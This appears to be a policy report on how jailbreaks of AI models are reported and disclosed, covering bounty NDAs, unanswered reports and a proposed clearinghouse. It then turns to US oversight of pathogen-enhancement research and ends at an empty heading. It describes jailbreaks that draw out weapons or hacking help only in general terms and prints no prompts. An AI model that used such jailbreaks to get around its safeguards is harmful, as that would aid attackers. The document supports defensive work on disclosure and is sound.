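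Partial fixes make it hard to decide when publication is safe. A paper that describes a blocked attack may help readers find a close variant that still works. As Anthropic acknowledges, some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. A finder who has agreed to wait for a fix before publishing could wait indefinitely. A fixed deadline protects the finder better, at some risk to the public.

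Developers cannot patch every downloaded copy of a model, so researchers who find an attack on one cannot simply wait for a complete fix before publishing. They need another way to decide when to publish, such as checking whether the attack also works on hosted models.

Researchers have been trying to adapt the process to AI for some years. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) called existing practice largely ad hoc and proposed a version of the process designed for machine learning. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025), which has 34 authors, asked developers for better reporting systems and protection for outside researchers. In this literature, a "flaw" is any behaviour that violates a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm, so the term is broader than "security vulnerability".

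### Missing channels and broad secrecy agreements

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has nowhere safe to report it. Both have tested leading models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and for governments. They know the existing channels well, and they might gain from a system that gives outside testers a larger role.

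By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay outsiders, through bug bounties, to find jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must accept a researcher, who then signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

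Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to how long these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) last and how much they cover. A researcher can't publish even after the company fixes the flaw, and may not be allowed to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. The agreements are therefore most likely to keep a report with one company when the jailbreak works on many companies' models. Some researchers refuse to sign. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology site Hacker News complained about the NDA, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but that signing was a lot to ask.

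Longpre and colleagues' findings look more favourable. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, nine allow public disclosure, including one each at Anthropic and OpenAI, and eight coordinate with other organisations, but only three accept anonymous reports. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the survey covers general systems for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. A researcher could easily mistake one company's rules for another's, or a company's general policy for its jailbreak policy. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

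Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs reports about model behaviour to an e-mail address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, described by the person who reported it, but it shows that a published address doesn't guarantee an answer from the company's staff.

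Developers that do respond rate the severity of the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A company that advertises how well its systems withstand attacks by outside testers has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation has contacts at several companies and still finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action.

### The developers' side

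According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google excludes jailbreaks because it considers disclosure programmes unsuited to problems that need long-term work. The argument has some force. A bounty works well when each report identifies a separate flaw that an engineer can fix, but if most jailbreaks share an underlying weakness, the company may learn little more from a thousand reports than from ten.

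Google relies on the reporting tools built into its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but got no acknowledgement. They could report unlawful content through a form that explicitly did not promise any action. Neither tool let them describe the method they had used to get the response. Even if a full repair takes years, a description of the method could help a company watch for people using it, so Google's reason doesn't explain why it has no suitable channel for these reports.

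The case for confidentiality is strongest for weapons, because a correct answer about how to make one stays dangerous after the developer fixes the model. A company can't easily check in advance what each finder will publish, so a blanket confidentiality agreement is simpler and safer for it than judging every paper. An agreement also protects the company if a finder and the company's staff disagree about which details are harmful.

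Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. Their model agreement would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected developers before then. The remaining disagreement is over whether the public may learn that a jailbreak existed, roughly how it worked and how long the company took to fix it. Those facts are much less useful to an attacker than the prompt, although a general description can still be an information hazard.

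Developers may also have good reasons to dispute a severity grade. An answer can look alarming but be wrong, and it may take a weapons specialist to tell. Less defensibly, a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a written record of a danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one possible cause of silence. They have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, and a shortage of staff would explain it equally well.

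### Anthropic's open programme for hacking

Anthropic runs a much more open programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It started the programme after the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

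Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is so much more open about hacking than about weapons. The timing supports them. But leaked answers about weapons also stay useful for longer, because defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it but can't patch a weapon's design. An open programme for hacking therefore carries less lasting risk, so Anthropic might have kept its weapons programme closed even under equal pressure.

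Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for submissions, accepted reports or time taken to fix them. The lack of payment could also matter, since Anthropic has written that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### A proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity criteria, narrow their NDAs and accept reports all year on a wide range of harms. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse with four jobs:

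- It would accept reports from outside researchers and users, after checking who they are.
- It would grade them by one set of criteria, with help from specialists.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
- It would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by developers, and release statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and the time each company took to fix them.

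Such a clearinghouse would solve the problem of a single flaw affecting many vendors, and no single company could bury a finding. A firm deadline would also limit the harm when a developer ignores a private report, the worst case in the earlier exposure calculation. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, an extremely valuable attack corpus, so its security would have to be at least as good as that of the companies it served. It would also depend on those companies for money and cooperation, unless a government required them to take part.

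A June 2026 CNAS proposal would give a similar role to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, share the results within government and authorise public disclosure. These agencies could probably protect the material well and put more pressure on companies. But researchers would need official permission to publish, and some might hesitate to hand new attacks to an intelligence agency that does its own hacking.

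A clearinghouse also needs an agreed severity scale. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating, which Ferreira reported in November, could serve as one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no individual vendor controls. The Forum's scale would technically meet that condition, but the companies being graded would still have written it.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of what a clearinghouse would need already exists. FLARE-AI is a free, open-source tool that turns one set of answers into a standard report for many recipients. Its developers released it as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. It has six required fields and asks further questions only when relevant. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers test it by reporting real flaws they had found. Users can send the report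 through the system or download it and handle the rest themselves.

One way to report a flaw is through CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report can pass into VINCE, the centre's existing system for software flaws. Specialists there review it and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it's warranted. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a number in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC can check whether other vendors have the same weakness, too. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says that a person who reports a problem in one model usually isn't checking for this.

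The link to CERT/CC gives a finder an established intermediary, which a developer may find harder to ignore than a stranger's e-mail. But neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can make a company fix a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that the demonstration delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They gave no count of reports sent and no example of a resulting fix. If use grows, the tool will also need to control who receives each report, because a report detailed enough to reproduce a jailbreak is itself an attack artifact, and one submission could put copies in a dozen places.

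### Sharing among companies

Large developers have their own private arrangement for sharing information about threats and flaws. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement in March 2025, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and models' dangerous abilities, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

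There is some evidence that members use the arrangement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information ranging from security vulnerabilities to "jailbreak repositories", and that this had helped them make their systems safer. Competing companies are therefore exchanging whole attack corpora as well as general warnings. The Forum also used the arrangement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes in biology and hacking.

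The update leaves out how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them and whether any company fixed a flaw as a result. Publishing simple totals would reveal nothing about the attacks. A commenter on an online forum noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public, which makes it hard to tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

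SpaceXAI is not one of the Forum's six members, although FAR.AI found its Grok 4.5 the cheapest of four leading models to break. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. Small firms that build products on these models would still depend on their suppliers for warnings. Sharing also doesn't give outside researchers the right to publish what they find, or settle whether someone who has signed one company's NDA may tell the other companies.

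## How governments oversee research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biologists were arguing over what to publish, and who should decide, long before AI researchers were, and governments have intervened far more in biology. The argument is mostly about enhancement research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. Many people call it gain-of-function research, but that term can cover any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, 2025). Supporters argue that viruses mutate anyway and that anticipating the changes helps people prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an altered virus could start a pandemic if it escaped or were released deliberately.

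A few US rules on this work are laws that bind everyone. Most are conditions on government research grants, so they directly affect only people who want that funding.

### Possession, publication and the Fink report

Two laws passed in 2002 require the US health and agriculture departments to list the biological agents and toxins that could do severe harm. A laboratory that holds anything on the lists has to register and write safety and security plans, whoever funds its work. In 2023 the register listed 8,599 people and 226 organisations. The Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps the register, mainly controls who may hold a dangerous agent and how they guard it, and has much less to do with what they publish.

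In February 2003, a group of 32 journal editors released their own guidelines for papers that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that they urged their colleagues to set up ways of reviewing such papers, ensure that manuscripts contained enough detail for independent verification, and remove dangerous information. Nobody could enforce the guidelines. The last two requests also conflict when the dangerous information is needed to verify the work. *Science* faced that conflict two decades later over the Microsoft-led study of DNA-screening software.

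An editor sees a paper only after the experiment is over. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed starting earlier. The Fink report identified seven kinds of experiment that people should review before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
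- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of species it can infect;
- help it evade diagnosis or detection;
- make a biological agent or toxin easier to use as a weapon.

The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such experiments first and refer hard cases to a national level. It did not want to ban the work. It also called for a national board of advisers, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has no power to stop an experiment or a paper. In a press statement, NSABB (2012) said that its recommendations go to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and to the health secretary.

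### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, the board received its hardest case, two papers on NIH-funded research into H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted the other to *Nature*. Each team had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The estimated death rate among people who caught H5N1 from birds was then about 60%, but there were no confirmed cases of one person infecting another.

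The board thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could evolve in this way, but also that the papers would enable others to make such a virus. In December it recommended that the journals publish both papers with certain details removed.

For that to work, someone had to keep the missing details and pass them to the people who needed them, but nobody had a system for doing so. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes a critical need for such a system and warns that many of the difficulties are legal. The non-profit IBBIS now keeps the DNA-screening data and passes it to the people who need it.

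In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting at which the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, in closed session, to read the new versions, question the researchers and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority also wanted that paper to leave out any further information that would let someone build a highly pathogenic virus that spreads through the air between mammals.

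All 18 voters had the same manuscript of Fouchier's paper, but they disagreed about what it already contained. The majority did not think the mutations he described produced a virus with both properties, so they saw no near-term danger of misuse. The minority thought the mutations did produce such a virus, and that the paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing which mutations to look for could improve flu monitoring in animals and help officials choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve differently, that watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly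 transmissible virus before it spread.

In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the board had come to understand better what the work meant for public health. But the papers and the evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild had also changed, so the reversal doesn't show that the board's original advice was wrong given what it knew in December. In April the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

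The board concluded that researchers and funders should identify such problems early in a project rather than wait for a finished manuscript. The Fink committee had wanted the same.

### The Dutch export licence

Collins noted that Fouchier's paper was also subject to Dutch law. The Dutch government had decided that sending it to an American journal could require an export licence under European rules on information with both peaceful and harmful uses. In March 2012 Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could block publication by refusing a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*.

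Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He then applied under protest and got the licence in April, according to Dutch slides on the website of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021).

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. In 2013 a district court sided with the government, so similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court's decision left open whether publishing a scientific paper can count as an export. Arms Control Law's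 *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the government nevertheless considered its approach vindicated.

The Dutch government could prosecute the author no matter who had funded the research, whereas the US advisers could make a recommendation and NIH could withhold money from later work. But the Dutch government used a trade law with exemptions for basic research, and Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of Dual-Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process*, asks whether trade controls suit the task. The Dutch science ministry also asked the country's Royal Academy how such research should be assessed and by whom.

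### Rules for whole projects, 2012 to 2024

The US government's next policies shifted review from individual papers to research projects. The government uses the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for life-sciences research that could easily be misused to do serious harm.

| Year | Measure | Research covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DURC policy | Federally funded work on 15 agents and toxins that could have any of seven dangerous effects | The funding agencies |
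| 2014 | DURC policy for institutions | The same agents and effects | A committee at the research institution, then the funding agency |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Selected enhancement research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The White House, with NIH identifying the projects |
| 2017 | P3CO framework | Projects expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The health department, after a review before funding |
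| 2024 | Combined policy | DURC on a longer list of agents, and research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, plus the agency's parent department for the pandemic group |

NIH issued the first DURC policy on March 29, 2012, the day the NSABB began its second H5N1 meeting. After a review, the funding agency could require a plan to reduce the risk. If weaker measures were inadequate, the government could classify the research as secret or stop paying for it (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). The seven research effects the policy covered largely followed the Fink report's list, but the policy omitted weaponisation and added two effects: making a population more susceptible to a pathogen, and recreating an extinct one.

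The H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories led to the pause in October 2014. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it thought the pause covered. Government advisers spent the next two years weighing risks and benefits, and in January 2017 the White House published guidance for a new kind of review. That December, the health department turned the guidance into a working procedure called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). No other department produced a review procedure under the guidance.

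Under P3CO, the oversight a project received depended heavily on how officials first classified it. NIH funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a US organisation, the EcoHealth Alliance, and reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor P3CO applied. Critics thought both should have applied, while others replied that the research had not made the virus more transmissible. The public could seldom examine such judgements, because the health department did not publish its review panel's assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after a referral.

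In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC and P3CO systems. The new policy's first category extended DURC to every agent on the select-agent lists. Its second category covered experiments that might make a pathogen with pandemic potential more transmissible or virulent, or better able to overcome existing immunity. COGR, an association of research universities, called this a vast expansion of the work that institutions and agencies had to review. Universities had until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

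### The executive order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) work. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

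The replacement policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, the suspension had stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on scientists' reactions to the policy.

According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, bills introduced in the House and Senate in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research. The funding agency could not overrule the board. The White House policy also provides for an independent board, but that board only makes recommendations.

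### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Research on a biological agent counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, they led only to a review, and only for research on 15 agents and toxins. They can now lead to a ban on research with any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments were designed to make a dangerous virus spread between mammals, so the government would almost certainly refuse to fund them today. The ban also covers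 creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

The second condition covers harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and the harm can include an information hazard. Officials may therefore consider what readers could do with the results, as well as what would happen if the organism escaped. In a footnote, the policy adds that the benefit of developing vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm, but it doesn't explain how this fits with a flat prohibition.

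A separate ban covers life-sciences research in "countries of concern" or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. Funding for work in other countries depends on whether their oversight is good enough.

### One proposal under the new rules

Suppose a virologist at a US university wants NIH to fund a study of a bird virus. The study might produce a version that can infect mammals, even though the virologist isn't trying to make one.

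Before applying, the virologist has to decide whether the study is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to that in writing. Research is potential DGOF if relevant experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think the outcome possible and highly unlikely. A "substantial risk" of the same outcome would make the study DGOF research and end the application, but the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". A virologist who puts the chance at 5% can't tell from the policy which category applies.

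The virologist decides that the study is potential DGOF research. The university must then involve its institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work. Members can't have a conflict of interest with the research. The policy encourages the university to add members of the local community and of its biosafety committee. The IRE and the virologist, who is also the applicant, write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits together.

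A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. The policy also directs agencies to state in every grant that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain it by deception, so a false certification could cost the university more than the grant.

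NIH then checks the attestation and can reclassify the study. If it is seriously considering the proposal, it asks the IRE and the virologist for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiments that will prevent them from becoming DGOF research. It also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and a warning to journals before the virologist submits a paper. The policy permits potential DGOF research after review, but a sentence in its definitions rules out using the plan to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". That sentence may mean that the changes have to remove the danger altogether, which would make the permission much narrower.

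The assessment and plan go to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. The ITPRB must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may use information from intelligence agencies. Its independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and some of its members will be government officials.

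The ITPRB should give NIH a recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". The policy sets no time limit for the university's analysis or NIH's checks, so the whole process could take much longer. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can request a review within 30 days. NIH makes the final funding decision. The ITPRB publishes a yearly report on its recommendations, with sensitive information removed.

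If NIH funds the study, the virologist has to follow the plan, and the IRE checks at least once a year that the virologist is doing so and that the plan still fits the risk. NIH has to approve any change to the plan.

Suppose the altered virus unexpectedly infects mammals. If the work may have become DGOF research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and NIH within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise or report such a result can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years, and the university can face the same penalties. Because missing a danger can be punished as well as hiding one, everyone has a reason to report doubtful cases.

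The process is much shorter if the virologist attests that the study is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. NIH still reviews the answer, but no assessment, plan or ITPRB recommendation is needed. The ITPRB may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the ITPRB could audit very few. Even at the maximum rate, a single false attestation would have a 75% chance of not being audited. Someone who made four false attestations would have about a 68% chance of having at least one audited, if the selections were independent.

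### Research outside the policy's reach

The policy binds institutions through federal funding. A university that takes any federal life-sciences funding has to check all its life-sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report DGOF and potential DGOF work to its main federal funder every year. However, the policy bans DGOF work only when the government pays for it. A company that receives no federal money is only encouraged to adopt similar oversight and warned that it might otherwise lose eligibility for federal funds later. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The select-agent laws still apply to private laboratories that hold a listed agent, but Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the DGOF ban to the private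 sector.

Journals have almost as much freedom as they had in 2003. The policy suggests that they consider setting up a review procedure for potential DGOF research, and that editors consider giving such manuscripts more scrutiny than ordinary peer review provides. Journals don't have to ask authors to identify sensitive details in their cover letters, but if one does, the authors have to describe the precautions they took and any conditions that the funder set. The government has more control over authors than over journals, because a funded project's mitigation plan can restrict what the authors share.

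The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved. A federally funded team may develop biological software and use it to design new forms of a pathogen. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism in a laboratory. The policy would therefore not have prohibited the Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins, even with federal funding, because nobody made the proteins. The White House science office is to set up a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

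### Missing guidance and a missing board

The policy's text is not entirely clear about when the system should start, although the government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presents the policy as a single, clear standard. Funding agencies had until October 18, 2026 (90 days) to establish the ITPRB and until November 17 (120 days) to give research institutions guidance. Universities have until January 16, 2027 (180 days) to set up their IREs. But the introduction also gives departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day period for its own guidance.

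By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the ITPRB existed. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, was still advising institutions to watch for the agencies' guidance, though its latest notice was dated November 16, a day before the 120-day deadline. NIH has separately proposed a laboratory safety policy that would extend its rules on genetic engineering to all biohazards. Public comments on NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on October 19, and the policy is still a draft.

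Under the July policy, the suspension ordered in May 2025 continues until both the guidance and the ITPRB are in place. The virologist's proposal would therefore have no board to review it, and the projects NIH has flagged as potential DGOF research remain paused.

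## The dispute over whether pathogen-research oversight works

Supporters and critics of pathogen oversight often judge it by different aims, such as preventing laboratory accidents, keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, stopping experiments whose risks outweigh their value, or earning the public's trust. Most people also want oversight to avoid blocking much useful science, which conflicts with the other aims. For example, ending all research on influenza would prevent every laboratory accident with influenza but leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

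### Why accidents and misuse are hard to measure

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) draws on 11 publications, seven of them commentaries, and on several biosecurity reports. None identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitively resulted from research that makes microbes more dangerous to people. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed didn't identify one either. The eighth thought that this research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". A few of the publications treated a laboratory accident as one possible origin of the pandemic.

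A record of no accidents, or of one disputed accident, can't show whether oversight works. Suppose enhancement research had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, and good oversight would halve that chance. The chance of avoiding such a pandemic for 20 years would be about 82% without the oversight and 90% with it, so avoiding one for that long would be only weak evidence that the oversight worked.

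Misuse is even harder to measure than accidents, which may leave a sick worker or an inspection report. Someone who gave up on a weapon because a paper lacked a detail leaves no trace. Intelligence agencies may know of some attempts but rarely publish what they know.

Evaluators therefore mostly examine how officials carry out reviews. GAO asks whether an overseer can review the relevant work, shares key information, has enough expertise, is independent of the people it oversees, and can enforce its decisions. It has applied the same test to nuclear safety and other fields where accidents are rare but very damaging. A system could pass this test and still fail to prevent an accident, but it can do little to prevent one if the dangerous proposals never reach the reviewers.

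### Four referrals in seven and a half years

By July 2025, funding agencies had sent the health department only four proposals for review under P3CO, the 2017 framework. All four came from NIH.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the first three projects, which all involved influenza. Two were bird-flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and that fell under the 2014 pause. The department's reviewers approved them in 2018, and NIH added the conditions the reviewers recommended, such as extra reporting. The reviewers also found the third project acceptable with further precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision that avoided enhancement. Three of the four projects became acceptable for funding after changes, and one received no money. The reviews therefore probably affected the few projects they covered, and at least one project evidently had a safer method available.

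Four is far fewer than the 200 to 300 proposals and projects that NIH supported each year on the agents in the older DURC policies. But most work on a dangerous agent doesn't enhance it, so the difference doesn't measure how many referrals were missed. When officials checked a few hundred projects on those agents against the DURC criteria, only a handful needed special attention (Medical Xpress, 2014), so the most worrying projects may be rare.

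The count of four referrals also excludes work that researchers abandoned before referral. If a proposal seemed to fall under P3CO, NIH's infectious-disease institute let the applicant go to department review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Oversight may therefore have prevented more risk, or discouraged more good research, than the count reflects.

### What GAO and the advisory board found in 2023

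For its 2023 audit, GAO read the department's policies and the records of the two bird-flu projects, and interviewed ten experts. Its main criticism was that agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but the department had never defined that phrase. One expert said some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear, but NIH's infectious-disease institute had written extra guidance advising staff to include doubtful cases.

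GAO also criticised the department for not disclosing who its reviewers were, because GAO couldn't judge whether they had the right expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the need to protect people, but thought the department could publish the reviewers' qualifications and explain how reviewers applied the criteria. The department neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and publish more about the process, and it had not carried out either one by December 2025.

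The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which had voted on the H5N1 papers in 2012, objected to a different part of the definition. P3CO covered only pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, and the board warned that officials could therefore overlook some dangerous research. It wanted the definition to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

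NIH's decision on the EcoHealth Alliance grant depended partly on such wording. NIH told GAO that the grant fell outside P3CO partly because nobody had shown that the new bat coronaviruses in question could infect people. Researchers had shown by 2013 that one bat coronavirus could infect human cells in a laboratory, but this did not prove that it could infect a person, and officials had to decide how much evidence was enough. NIH later added a condition to the grant requiring the researchers to stop work on certain altered viruses if the viruses' growth increased by a set amount.

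### What practitioners said about the 2024 policy

Forty-five biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 to discuss the policy due to take effect the following May. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyses more than 200,000 words of transcripts from the meeting.

Participants said they couldn't tell what the policy covered. It listed changes to a pathogen's host range as a concern, but one participant pointed out that university researchers make such changes to ordinary bacteria all the time. The policy required a risk mitigation plan for some projects, but participants didn't know whether that meant changing the experiment, using another organism or restricting publication. One participant had about 200 approved projects and wondered whether all of them would need a new review.

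Funding agencies had not yet issued guidance, and at least one university had put off its preparations until they did. Participants also complained that the government was adding work without funding it. Some predicted that researchers would learn to word their proposals to avoid review, and that the policy would produce paperwork without making anyone safer.

Most participants nevertheless seemed to support the policy's purpose. One who had served on an intelligence panel said that the rules responded to a real risk, but one that was very hard to explain outside a classified setting.

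The workshop has clear limits as evidence. The organisers invited people through professional networks, and Gillum and colleagues don't report how many held each view. Participants were predicting problems with a policy that never took effect, and they had an interest in a lighter workload. But they would have had to apply the rules, so any confusion they had about what the rules meant is direct evidence that the rules were unclear.

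### The projects paused in 2025

The 2025 suspension, which paused 40 projects according to a report in *Science*, gives some idea of what happens when officials apply a broad definition. 虎嗅网 carried the report in Chinese translation, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) includes its opening in English.

About half of the paused projects studied tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually expect to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some others studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more studies.

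The tuberculosis pauses may be easier to defend than they look. If some of those projects could have made the bacterium drug-resistant, the existence of treatments would be little reassurance. The antibody pauses are much harder to justify as protection against a laboratory-made pandemic. NIH paused nearly twice as many projects in 2025 as the 21 it identified under the 2014 pause, and ten times as many as were ever sent for department review under P3CO. The pauses had become much broader, but these counts don't measure how much danger NIH averted or how much useful research it delayed.

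### Too weak, too broad or badly carried out

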